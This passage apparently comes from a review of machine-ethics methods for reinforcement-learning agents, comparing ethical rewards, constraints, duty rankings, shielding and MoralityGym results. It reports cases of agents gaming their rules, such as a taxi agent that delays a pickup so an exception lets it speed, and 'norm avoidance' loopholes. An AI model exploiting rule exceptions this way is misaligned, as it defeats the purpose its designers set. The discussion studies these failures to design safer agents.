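Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, gave agents several ethical principles at once. Their PriENE agents pursue their own reward, in line with egoism, and also check after each action whether it improved three other measures. The utilitarian measure is the sum of all agents' well-being, the maximin measure is the well-being of the worst-off agent, and the egalitarian measure is the total deviation from the average, Σᵢ |uᵢ − μ|, where uᵢ is agent i's well-being and μ is the mean. Each principle produces a sanction that depends on whether its measure improved, worsened or stayed the same, and the agent adds the average sanction to its ordinary reward.

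In this version of the berry game, each agent can collect only one colour of berry, and some colours are more plentiful. Woodgate and Ajmeri trained five groups and ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. The table gives the average number of berries accumulated.

| Group | Total | Richest agent | Poorest agent | Episode length | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriENE | 78.64 | 35.00 | 2.81 | 106.85 | 0.37 |
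| Maximin | 79.51 | 37.95 | 2.09 | 106.20 | 0.42 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 29.28 | 3.23 | 94.83 | 0.38 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 42.90 | 1.96 | 100.55 | 0.48 |
| Egoism | 69.12 | 35.48 | 2.06 | 95.08 | 0.43 |

The combined agents had the lowest inequality and came second on the poorest agent's share and on the total. But agents with a single principle often failed to achieve its aim. Maximin agents left the poorest with 2.09 berries, hardly more than the 2.06 under egoism, though they gathered the largest total. This partly agrees with RAWL·E, where the hungriest agent didn't eat significantly more either.

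PriENE agents accumulated 9.5 more berries in total than egoists did. The poorest agent got less than one of these and the richest got none, so most went to agents in the middle. One possible reason is that each sanction depends only on the direction of a change, not its size, so a throw that rescues a starving neighbour is rewarded no more than one that barely helps.

Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and report no significance tests or spread between runs. PriENE and the egalitarian agents differ by only 0.01 in the Gini index, which may well be due to chance. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of her doctoral work, Woodgate (2025) describes the berry scenarios as abstracted and plans to study how the right choice of principles depends on context.

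### Praise, blame and self-sacrifice

The reward can also come from how other agents react. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, based agents on virtue ethics, which emphasizes character over rules or consequences. In his simulated world, BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island. Each day they cross a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food. An agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water. It drowns unless another agent that took the same bridge rescues it, and if the rescue fails, both die. Agents can also ask each other where the food is and beg for some.

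An agent's character consisted of three numbers between −1 and 1, for courage, generosity and honesty. It shared food with a beggar if its generosity was above 0, and attempted a rescue if its courage exceeded the strength of the current that day. After responding to a request, it adjusted the relevant number according to whether the response had brought it closer to its goal. Stenseke gave different populations different goals. Selfish agents tried to protect their own food and safety, while others tried to win praise and avoid blame from the agents they dealt with. When an agent died, a newcomer usually inherited the average character of two others, so both learning and natural selection shaped the population.

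Stenseke repeated each experiment ten times for 1,000 days. Converted to deaths per day, his results were about 15 for selfish agents, 12 for agents that did not learn, 11 for agents that sought praise, and 9 for agents with a hybrid of selfish and selfless goals. The praise-seeking agents learned to help others, but they did only slightly better than agents that did not learn, because praise encouraged them to attempt hopeless rescues and give away food they needed.

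In a further test, agents could copy the character of a more successful agent with the same goal. Copying slightly reduced deaths in the hybrid population but raised them to about 20 a day among selfish agents, who had become more effective at acting selfishly.

Despite the title, BridgeWorld has no resource that the agents can exhaust. An agent that reaches the right island receives food however many others have been there. The "tragedy" is that refusals to help add up until everyone is worse off, so the simulation tests beneficence and honesty but not restraint. Stenseke acknowledges that the death rate does not measure equality, respect or justice, and that his agents never face a conflict between virtues because each kind of request involves only one.

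### Inequity aversion

Many later rewards for social concern build on the 2018 study by Hughes and colleagues, which did test restraint. They adapted a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. If agent i receives rᵢ and there are N agents, its utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The number α sets how much the agent minds being behind the others, and β how much it minds being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, an agent with 4 apples among neighbours with 10 and 1 would have a utility of 4 − 15 − 0.075, or about −11.

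The formula describes a single round, but agents in a harvesting game pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at any one step would mostly mean comparing one apple with none. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced the rewards in the two penalty terms with running totals that fade over time, eⱼ(t) = γλ·eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t), where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the totals fade. Each agent could see every other agent's total at every step.

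Fading totals give a small β a larger effect than its size suggests, because the agent receives a penalty for a lead at every step until the lead fades. If γλ is 0.95, β is 0.05 and only one agent is eating, the penalties for a single apple add up to 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1, equal to the reward for the apple.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately in groups of five agents that could fine each other with a beam. In Clean Up, aversion to being ahead increased both cleaning and the harvest if enough agents had it, while aversion to being behind did not help. In the orchard, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, while aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it.

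They explain both effects by timing. The damage from overharvesting arrives long after the act, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the two. An inequity penalty arrives at once, so it gives agents an early signal of the harm. An agent that eats while others clean loses utility immediately, and an agent penalized for having less than others fines the overharvesters while they are still picking.

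The orchard result is poor evidence of regard for others, though. When one envious agent keeps four ordinary ones in check, the four hold back because taking too many apples now lowers their own reward, and the envious agent acts because its reward falls when it has less than the others. The stock of apples benefits, as it did in the 2017 orchard when constant fighting kept the pickers away.

### Altruism and fairness combined

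Inequity aversion has an obvious gap, since an agent can satisfy it by making everyone equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which they posted online in July 2026, add a positive interest in what others receive. For two agents, the utility is

u = (α·R_self^ρ + (1 − α)·R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the discounted sum of the rewards an agent goes on to receive, α is now the weight on the agent's own return and ρ controls concern for fairness. When ρ = 1, the utility is a plain weighted average, and inequality as such doesn't matter. (Wei and colleagues place this point at ρ = 0, but there the formula already approaches a geometric mean, which favours equality.) As ρ falls further, the lower return counts for more and more, and in the limit only the lower one counts, as in maximin.

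The Clean Up experiments used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so an agent gave its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. The agent's utility is 5 if both receive 5, but only 0.02 if it receives 10 and its partner receives nothing.

Wei and colleagues trained each type of agent pair ten times in a hard version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts fail. With the combined preference, both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning in nine of the ten runs. With inequity aversion, this happened in two runs. It never happened when agents learned from their own rewards or from the pair's average reward, because one agent always cleaned while the other ate. Pairs with the combined preference also gathered the most apples, about 310 per episode, compared with 180 under the average reward and 140 under inequity aversion. Inequity aversion reduced inequality mainly because the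 free rider left some apples for the cleaner, and these pairs cleaned no more than selfish pairs did.

Very strong altruism backfired. When α became extremely small, cleaning remained high, but the agents no longer shared the work or the apples evenly.

There is little evidence that these rewards teach agents restraint. In the orchard, pairs with the combined preference gathered about 720 apples per episode and used the trees sustainably, while inequity-averse pairs gathered 430 and left hardly any apples on the trees. But this comparison rests on a single random seed. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference. At −10, harvests still fell during training, but by less. Agents that strip an orchard together can end up perfectly equal, so a preference for fairness gives them little reason to stop.

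Another limitation Wei and colleagues mention is that their agents rarely punish free riders. Because the agents count a partner's losses as their own, fines are unattractive to them, which may leave them open to exploitation.

### Estimating how others are doing

All of these methods except the praise-seeking version of BridgeWorld give the learner direct access to the other agents' rewards or well-being. Mohamed and colleagues removed that access. In their self-referenced method, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the prediction to what another agent saw and did to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in a standard formula such as inequity aversion.

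During training, each agent still needs the observations and actions of all the others, though at test time it acts only on its own observation. The estimates can match the true rewards only if all the agents value the same things.

In one version, Mohamed and colleagues added the estimated social term to the reward. In another, they used it only to adjust how strongly each action counts in the policy update. They also let agents estimate the rewards others would soon receive. This matters in Clean Up, where an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off although apples will soon grow for it. They tuned every method on some random seeds and then retrained it from scratch on eight others, which is more careful than the procedure in the studies above.

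In Clean Up with five agents, the most productive method used the true rewards and added the others' average outcome to each agent's own. It left the poorest agent with nothing, and the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Agents trained with inequity aversion, estimated rewards and the look-ahead gathered about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. The poorest agent also received more than twice as much as it did under inequity aversion with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that knowing the exact rewards was a handicap. With the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether, so the researchers had to use a weak penalty.

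Their orchard results are less encouraging. With seven agents, the best self-referenced method doubled the harvest of ordinary self-interested learners, and its agents picked their apples four times later in the episode on average. Methods with access to the true rewards produced larger harvests, but almost all of the increase went to one agent. Inequity aversion with true rewards did far worse than self-interest, with a total group return of −1,935, because agents that fell behind fired at those ahead and each hit reduced the target's reward by 50. Hughes and colleagues had found that the same aversion protected the orchard, so whether it leads to restraint or conflict seems to depend on details of the game and the training.

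One control in this orchard rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored the other agents, yet it had the highest Nash welfare, which increases with a larger harvest and a more even split. This raises doubts about using welfare to measure concern for others, because a designer who reported only Nash welfare could mistake better-tuned selfishness for such concern.

Mohamed and colleagues also changed what the agents could see and what they valued, and retrained them each time a view changed. When each agent saw only the area around itself, the version that adjusts the policy update still worked in both games, but the version with inequity aversion in the reward collapsed because its look-ahead, which had helped when agents saw the whole map, now produced false gaps between agents. In another experiment, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The self-referenced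 methods still divided the total return more evenly than their true-reward counterparts, but no method gave the agents an equal return, because those that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest.

### What each reward requires, and who benefits

The methods differ in how much an agent must know about the others, and in who ends up bearing the cost.

| Reward | Information about others | Who gained | Who bore the cost |
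|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (RAWL·E) | Everyone's well-being, and whether another action would have helped | The worst-off agent | Unclear, as there are no results by plot |
| Averaged principles (PriENE) | Everyone's well-being | Mostly agents in the middle | Almost nobody, compared with egoism |
| Praise and blame | Reactions from the agents it deals with | Agents that needed food or rescue | Rescuers and givers, some of whom died |
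| Inequity aversion | Everyone's recent rewards | The group, in the 2018 experiments | Agents that pulled ahead |
| Altruism and fairness | The rewards others go on to receive | The agent that would have done all the cleaning | The agent that would have been a free rider |
| Self-referenced inequity aversion | Others' observations and actions during training | The poorest agent in Clean Up | The richest agent, and the total harvest |

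It also matters whether an agent needs the information only during training or also while it acts. A designer who controls the simulation can calculate a reward from anything in it, and the agent no longer needs the reward once training is over. RAWL·E agents and the inequity-averse agents of 2018 also see everyone's well-being or recent rewards while they act. Without that information, a RAWL·E agent could not tell which neighbour was worst off, however well it had learned to help. The agents trained by Wei and colleagues and by Mohamed and colleagues choose their actions from their own view of the map, so they have to rely on visible signs of need, such as a dirty river or a thinning patch of trees.

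## Experiments with limits and priorities in place of added rewards

An ethical reward attaches a penalty to each violation, which a large enough gain can outweigh. If an agent loses 10 points for stripping a patch of trees, it will strip the patch whenever it expects to gain more than 10. Ethical embedding avoids this by setting the penalty above every possible gain, so the designer must be able to work out those gains. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against penalties altogether when rewards have no upper bound, because the agent may always find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

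He also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. An agent with a negative reward would then gain by committing a violation, and an agent that had already committed one would lose nothing by committing more.

### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

A weighted sum has another limitation, even when all the gains are small. Suppose an agent in an orchard can choose among three policies, and stripping a patch counts as a violation.

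| Policy | Apples per episode | Violations per episode | Combined reward at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Moderate | 32 | 1 | 32 − w |
| Greedy | 37 | 2 | 37 − 2w |

The moderate policy beats the careful one only if w is below 2, and beats the greedy one only if w is above 5, so no weight makes it the best of the three. The agent learns the greedy policy when w is below 3.5 and the careful policy when w is above 3.5. A designer who would accept one violation per episode but not two might well prefer the moderate policy, but can't get it by adjusting w.

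On a graph of apples against violations, the moderate policy lies below the straight line between the other two. Singh and colleagues explain that a weighted sum can only select points on the edge of the convex hull, which is the shape enclosed by a string pulled tight around a set of points.

An agent could also toss a coin before each episode to choose between the careful and the greedy policy. It would average 33.5 apples and one violation, which is better than the moderate policy, so the designer loses nothing on average. But half of its episodes would contain two violations, which never happens under the moderate policy. The limitation therefore matters only if an episode with no violations doesn't make up for one with two.

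### Setting a limit on the average

A constraint on average violations can be written as:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the individual reward over an episode, C is the number of violations, d is the limit and E is the average over episodes.

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method. The agent learns from r − λc, its individual reward at each step minus a penalty λ for each violation. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the penalty:

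λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

where Ĉ is the recent average number of violations per episode and η controls the size of the adjustment. The algorithm also keeps λ between zero and a maximum. If the limit is 0.5, η is 0.1 and the agent has averaged 2.5 violations, the penalty rises by 0.2. The designer chooses how many violations to accept, and repeated adjustments find the price that achieves it.

When there are several agents, each can have its own penalty. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent's penalty rises after each episode in which the agent misses its threshold, so agents that repeatedly miss their thresholds face higher penalties than agents that comply.

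The Lagrangian method still has the limitation of a weighted sum, because the agent maximises a weighted sum at every stage of training. In the orchard example with a limit of one violation, the penalty would move towards 3.5. At that value the careful and greedy policies are equally good, and the agent could meet the limit by alternating between them.

### Judging the average or each episode

Singh and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They used Craftax, a survival game in which a single agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores levels that differ from one episode to the next. They set up three dilemmas in which breaking a rule was meant to pay:

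- In No Killing, the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, bats and snails. They are an easy source of food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five squares away.

The researchers trained four groups of agents. The first received a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, and in some versions the episode also ended after the first or fourth violation. The second learned from a weighted sum that multiplied the same penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. The third had a Lagrangian constraint with a limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode on average. The fourth learned from an objective that judges every episode separately.

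Judging averages and judging episodes differ in the order of two operations. Let G be the pair of total individual reward and total ethical reward for an episode, and let u be a function that turns G into a single score.

- Judging the average: u(E[G])
- Judging each episode: E[u(G)]

If u is a weighted sum, the two are always equal. They can differ only if u is not linear, so Singh and colleagues used a function with a sharp drop. For an agent allowed k violations per episode, it is

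u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) · R − v

where v is the number of violations and R the individual reward. The logistic function σ is close to 1 when the agent is within its budget and close to 0 when it isn't. This is the softened form of lexicographic priority.

Suppose the budget is one violation, and two agents each earn 35 points in every episode and average one violation. One agent commits one violation every time, while the other alternates between none and two. If the score is calculated from averages, both get about 34. If each episode is scored separately, the steady agent still gets 34, but the other gets 35 in its clean episodes and −2 in its bad ones, for an average of 16.5.

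Singh and colleagues trained the agent on this score by giving it a reward at each step equal to the change in u, so that the rewards add up to the score for the whole episode. They also gave the agent its running totals, because the right action depends on how much of the budget it has already used.

### Results in the survival game

The researchers tested every trained agent in a version of the game that counted violations without penalising them or ending the episode. Each setting had three training runs and about 2,400 test episodes in all.

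An agent trained without any ethical requirement had an average return of 37.1. It killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes and took about five too many units of wood in a typical Sustainability episode. In No Killing, bringing violations close to zero reduced the return by between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16%, with every method. When Singh and colleagues plotted average return against average violations, the results for all four methods lay along the same curve.

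They then compared agents that had similar returns in No Killing. The "worst tenth" in the table is the average number of violations in the 10% of episodes that had the most.

| Training | Return | Episodes with any violation | Episodes with more than one | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
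| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with a per-episode budget almost never exceeded it, but it killed more creatures overall than the Lagrangian agent. These percentages imply about 56 kills per 100 episodes, compared with just under 50 for the Lagrangian agent. The budgeted agent spread its kills more evenly across episodes, as its objective required, and acted as if the first kill in each episode carried almost no penalty.

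The weighted-sum agent looks far worse, but Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to it because its return was also about a point higher. However, higher returns on the shared curve go with more violations, and this agent killed over 90 creatures per 100 episodes, so part of its bad record comes from a more permissive setting. The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer, and the gap there is statistically significant but small, at 0.9 percentage points.

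Singh and colleagues gave a weighted-sum agent the same running totals, and its worst episodes were about as bad as those of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar return, so seeing the totals doesn't explain the result.

The gap was much larger for wood. At a return of about 34.5, the agent with a per-episode budget committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. In the worst tenth of episodes, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. The 10% and 1.14 figures can't both describe one pool of episodes, because if a tenth of them had at least two violations each, the worst tenth would average at least two. Both figures could be right if the researchers averaged the results of separate training runs and most of the bad episodes came from one run. That may be what happened, since one run in this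 dilemma did collapse. Singh and colleagues also call this a weaker test, because an extra unit of wood was worth only slightly more than the small charge for taking it, so the agents had little reason to use their budget.

The constraint never mattered in Proportional Force, because even the agent with no ethical requirement hardly ever attacked from a distance. A low rate of such attacks there therefore isn't evidence of restraint.

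This dilemma exposed a problem with learning the score from examples. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues fitted u to pairs of episodes labelled with their own rule. None of the Proportional Force episodes contained more than one violation, and the fitted function rated three violations as better than one. An agent that learned from it lost about 1.5 points of return and was no safer. An ethical objective learned from data on well-behaved agents may give bad guidance as soon as an agent misbehaves.

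### When a per-episode limit is worth having

The simplest method, a fixed penalty of 10 in the version that never ended the episode, did well enough if the aim is to have practically no violations. Agents trained this way broke the rule in about 1% of No Killing episodes and had a return of 31.8. The strict per-episode objective brought violations even closer to zero but had a lower return of 30.9. The per-episode objective is most useful when the designer can tolerate a few violations but not many at once.

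Singh and colleagues argue that ethical violations are usually of this kind, since good conduct in one episode does nothing for a creature killed in another. They accept that the average is the right target for limits such as bandwidth, where only long-run use matters. Shared resources can be of either kind. If a fishery recovers fully from a season of heavy fishing, average catch may be a sensible measure. In the 2017 orchard, a bare patch stayed bare for the rest of the episode, so later restraint couldn't undo the damage from one bout of overharvesting.

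The agent harvests alone, so no other agent could exploit its restraint by taking the wood it left, as defectors did in the orchard of Guo and colleagues. The estimates are also imprecise because each setting had only three training runs, and a few thousand test episodes can show that violations are rare but not that they never happen. Singh and colleagues plan to extend the work to social dilemmas.

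### Ranking duties above reward

An agent can also put duties first each time it chooses an action. Alcaraz uses an agent that learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations that each action will lead to. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

His example is a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. A parking space is available nearby, so stopping on the road is forbidden.

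| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h, and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a million points. With a penalty instead, it would stop on the road unless the penalty were above 40.

Under a strict ranking, even a tiny difference in expected violations overrides any difference in reward. Learned estimates are never exact, so an agent may reject a good action because of an error in the third decimal place. Alcaraz therefore also tested a version with a tolerance, in which the agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest. This makes the agent more practical, but within the margin it again chooses by reward. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi took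 a forbidden short cut across the pavement.

In the full system, named π-NoCCHIO, the rules have exceptions, and the system models an argument between the interested parties over whether a rule applies. A taxi company might claim that taxis may stop on the road to let customers in, and the police might reply that this doesn't hold when there is parking nearby. If the rule still applies after the argument and the taxi has broken it, the agent records a violation.

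Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid. In one version of the task it earned 77 of a possible 79 points, and in another it earned the maximum of 140.5, with no violations in either. But in the second version, the taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger, because it then counted as running late and the rules allowed it to speed. This defeated the purpose of the speed limit, though the designers' rules did not count it as a violation.

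Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. In one of his examples, several households draw on a shared pool of energy. A household may buy extra energy from the national grid only if it has taken less from the pool than it needs. It can therefore take slightly too little on purpose, buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise.

To discourage such tricks, Alcaraz made the agent track whether it had caused an exception itself, by choosing an action that made the exception more likely when another action would not have. Not benefiting from such an exception then became the agent's next priority after avoiding violations. He tried three versions of this on six small test cases. An agent that simply maximised reward behaved acceptably in one case, and the three versions did so in four, five and all six. The cases have only a handful of states and no chance events, so the results are weak evidence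 that the method would work in a larger simulation.

Ranking had already worked in the donation-box game, but the taxi experiment shows that such results need careful interpretation, because a count of violations is useful only if violations are well defined.

### Duties written as logic

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express a duty as a logical formula and use the reward only to describe the agent's task. ("Deontic" means concerned with duty.) A formula might require the agent to have at least a 0.85 probability of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal. They argue that a formula is easier to get right than a reward when duties concern how and in what order to do things. A home-care robot rewarded for speed, for example, might serve breakfast before the shower or rush someone who wants to linger over coffee.

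The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula, then goes through the states one by one. In each state, it rules out actions that would make the probability of fulfilling the duty too low, and switches to one of the others only if that increases the expected reward. It stops when no single allowed change would increase the expected reward.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the result is a local optimum, so a better policy may exist, but the agent could reach it only by changing its action in several states at once. They also argue that the duty holds throughout, but that part of the proof seems to have a gap. The algorithm as printed checks the probability from the state whose action it is changing, while the duty concerns the probability from the start. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the agent has a 50% chance of reaching a state from which success is certain. Its overall chance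 of success is 0.5, which is enough. If it switches in that state to a more rewarding action with a 50% chance of success, the action passes the check, but the overall chance falls to 0.25, which is below the threshold.

The experiments used environments with four and six states, small enough to find the best policy by trying every possible one. The algorithm found the best policy in the four-state environment but got stuck at a worse one in the six-state environment. Adding random changes helped, but with the hazard formula the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even at the best setting.

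Alcaraz objects that the method has to store how likely each action is to lead to each state, which is unrealistic in a large environment, and that it doesn't handle conflicting duties. The method also treats other agents as part of the environment's randomness, so it doesn't yet cover several learners harvesting the same stock.

### When safety algorithms fail to learn

A limit may also fail because the agent never learns to meet it. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The agent has to reach a goal square and may pull levers or push bystanders on the way. Its reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly and unharmed.

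The designers rank the moral rules, for example by placing "do not personally harm anyone" above "minimise the number harmed". An agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it follows each rule, with much larger weights on higher rules. With two rules, the weights are 200 and 1. These weights preserve the ranking because compliance with each rule lies between 0 and 1, so even perfect compliance with all the lower rules cannot outweigh a noticeable loss on a higher one.

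Rosen and colleagues compared five kinds of agent in 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. These were a random agent, a PPO agent trained only to reach the goal, a PPO agent with a fixed penalty for moral costs, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and an agent trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits each policy update to keep costs within bounds. The table gives some of the scores, where 1 is perfect.

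| Scenario | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | CPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic lever | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.297 |
| Seven-switch track | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.051 |
| Push one person to save five | 0.520 | 0.889 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.508 |
| Push or sacrifice itself | 0.071 | 0.977 | 0.266 | 0.792 | 0.818 |

The agent with the fixed penalty had the highest score in all 14 combinations. CPO generally came second, though it scored below the random agent in two. The Lagrangian agent scored below the random agent in 13 of the 14, and above the agent with no moral training in only four. A random agent can do fairly well because it sometimes pulls a lever by accident, while an agent trained only on the task goes straight to its goal.

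The theory might lead a designer to expect the opposite, but this result doesn't show that constraints are worse than penalties in general. The fixed penalty had a weight of 50 in a game where reaching the goal was worth 100, so the designers had already chosen a penalty that suited the size of the reward. Rosen and colleagues also list a different software library and different training settings for the fixed-penalty agent than for the two constrained agents. In four combinations, the Lagrangian agent's score matched the task-only agent's to three decimal places, which suggests that the moral cost had hardly affected what it learned. The same general method worked well in the survival game.

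The limit on moral cost was zero, which may not have been achievable in dilemmas where somebody is harmed whatever the agent does. In that case, a Lagrangian penalty keeps growing because the agent is always over the limit. Before setting a limit, a designer has to know that some policy can meet it.

### Blocking forbidden actions

The surest way to prevent a known violation is to make it impossible. In a method called shielding, a separate program checks the agent's options at each step and removes the forbidden ones. A shield in an orchard could stop an agent from picking the last apple in a patch.

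Singh and colleagues decided against shielding because the safety would come from the shield rather than from the agent. An agent that has never been able to take the last apple may have learned nothing about whether to take it. Its clean record is evidence that the shield works, and the agent might take every apple in the patch as soon as someone removed the shield.

Shielding can also leave an agent unprepared while the shield is still in place. Alcaraz discusses a design in which a supervisor passes a list of permitted actions to a learning agent, which then picks the most rewarding one. A permitted action may still lead to a situation where every option is forbidden. Because the agent has learned to predict reward but not violations, it can't anticipate this situation, and it has no basis for choosing the least bad option once there.

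Researchers can test what a shielded agent has learned by switching the shield off or by counting how often it intervenes. If an agent tries to take the last apple a hundred times per episode and the shield stops it every time, the orchard survives, but the agent has not learned restraint.

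## Arguments and human judgements on whether rewarded conduct is ethical

Suppose a designer switches off the shield and the agent still leaves the last apple in every patch. Somebody who calls this agent ethical could mean any of three things:

- Its conduct matches a rule, such as never picking the last apple in a patch.
- The rule captures what people mean by respecting others.
- The agent acts for the right reasons, for example because its neighbours will need the apples.

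A simulation can test whether conduct matches a rule, since the program can record every violation. The designers wrote the rule themselves, so the simulation can't test whether it is a good one, and they have to argue for it or ask people about it.

A simulation can give partial evidence about an agent's reasons. Researchers can change one feature at a time, such as whether its neighbours already have plenty of apples, and see whether the agent acts differently. In the donation-box game, agents couldn't see how many apples the others had, so they can't have been responding to a neighbour's hunger. But even if an agent does respond to hunger, it is a philosophical question whether that amounts to acting for a moral reason.

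### A Pac-Man that spares the ghosts

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when we are entitled to call a trained agent's conduct moral. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what moral standards have in common with other standards, such as those of self-interest. One of its ideas is that "getting things right" takes more than choosing the right action. A person who donates to Doctors Without Borders gets things right if they do it because people are dying, but not if they do it to look good.

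For reinforcement learning, Knoks and Slavkovik propose that the agent needs a reward function for morality, separate from the reward for its own task. A policy counts as moral if it maximises the moral reward. The ethical reward in the donation-box game fits this description. Knoks and Slavkovik give a Pac-Man agent trained not to eat ghosts as an example of a system that doesn't fit it. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) describe that agent in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*.

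In this video game, Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him, and special capsules let him eat the ghosts for a short time. The agent gains 10 points for a dot, 200 for a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. Noothigattu and colleagues declared eating ghosts undesirable purely for the demonstration. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what rewards would explain examples of behaviour, instead of giving the agent this rule.

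Noothigattu and colleagues used demonstrations from another agent in place of human ones. They had trained that agent with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and they made it act at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm inferred rewards of about −971 for eating a ghost, −234 for losing, 55 for winning and 3 for a dot. An agent trained on these rewards ate 0.03 ghosts and scored 1,269 points per game on average, close to the maximum of 1,370 possible without eating ghosts.

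A second agent learned from the game's own points and averaged 1,676. Noothigattu and colleagues then trained a controller to switch between the two policies. At moderate settings, it used the points-based policy until the ghosts became edible, then the cautious policy until the danger of eating one had passed. The result depended sharply on how much weight the controller gave to the inferred rewards. At 0.215 or less, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none.

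The agent's conduct clearly matched the rule about ghosts, but Knoks and Slavkovik object that there is no principled basis for calling it moral, because the inferred rewards mix that rule with the ordinary aims of eating dots and winning. No reward function represents morality alone, so the system cannot distinguish a morally good move from one that only helps the agent play well.

The designers could have avoided the problem in this experiment, since they had a separate penalty for eating ghosts and hid it to imitate learning from people. Real human demonstrations would come with no such penalty, so the objection would be harder to answer.

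Knoks and Slavkovik's test identifies the moral standard that the designers used, but that standard may be terrible even when it has its own reward. They discuss an example by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It learns to ask a companion first and then do whichever is ethical. In one version of the world, killing three people earns 3 units of "ethical utility". Knoks and Slavkovik find this moral theory very odd, but they count the separate ethical reward as a strength of the example.

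They also criticise later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for ranking several values in a fixed order. Most philosophers think that the relative importance of a person's welfare and a promise can change with the situation, even though saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner. Another objection is that the work treats the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and lets it rank above some others. The donation-box game avoids this second problem because individual reward always comes last.

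Vishwanath, Slavkovik and colleagues made a broader complaint in a 2024 review. In most of the studies, researchers didn't state which ethical view they were applying. Many studies used grid worlds with forbidden squares, which were hard to distinguish from ordinary safety problems, and in one, a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like. Researchers also tended to compare an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than one that followed a different ethical theory.

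The reviewers warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around the developers' own moral judgements. But they accept that constraints and multiple objectives can produce a good deal of ethical behaviour, and they want researchers to treat that as established and work on how to represent ethics.

### When reliable conduct is enough

Someone concerned mainly with safety could reply that an agent's reasons don't matter. If it leaves enough apples for its neighbours, doing so for the wrong reason makes them no worse off. Knoks and Slavkovik partly agree. They point out that even very simple agents can harm people, and that designers should minimise the harm whether or not such agents deserve to be called moral.

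The reply holds when the rule is good and the agent will work only in conditions like those designers have tested it in. It is much weaker when conditions may change, because the agent's behaviour then depends on what it responds to. Dargasz calls the missing property moral robustness, meaning that a morally irrelevant change, such as where somebody falls into a river, should not affect whether the agent acts ethically.

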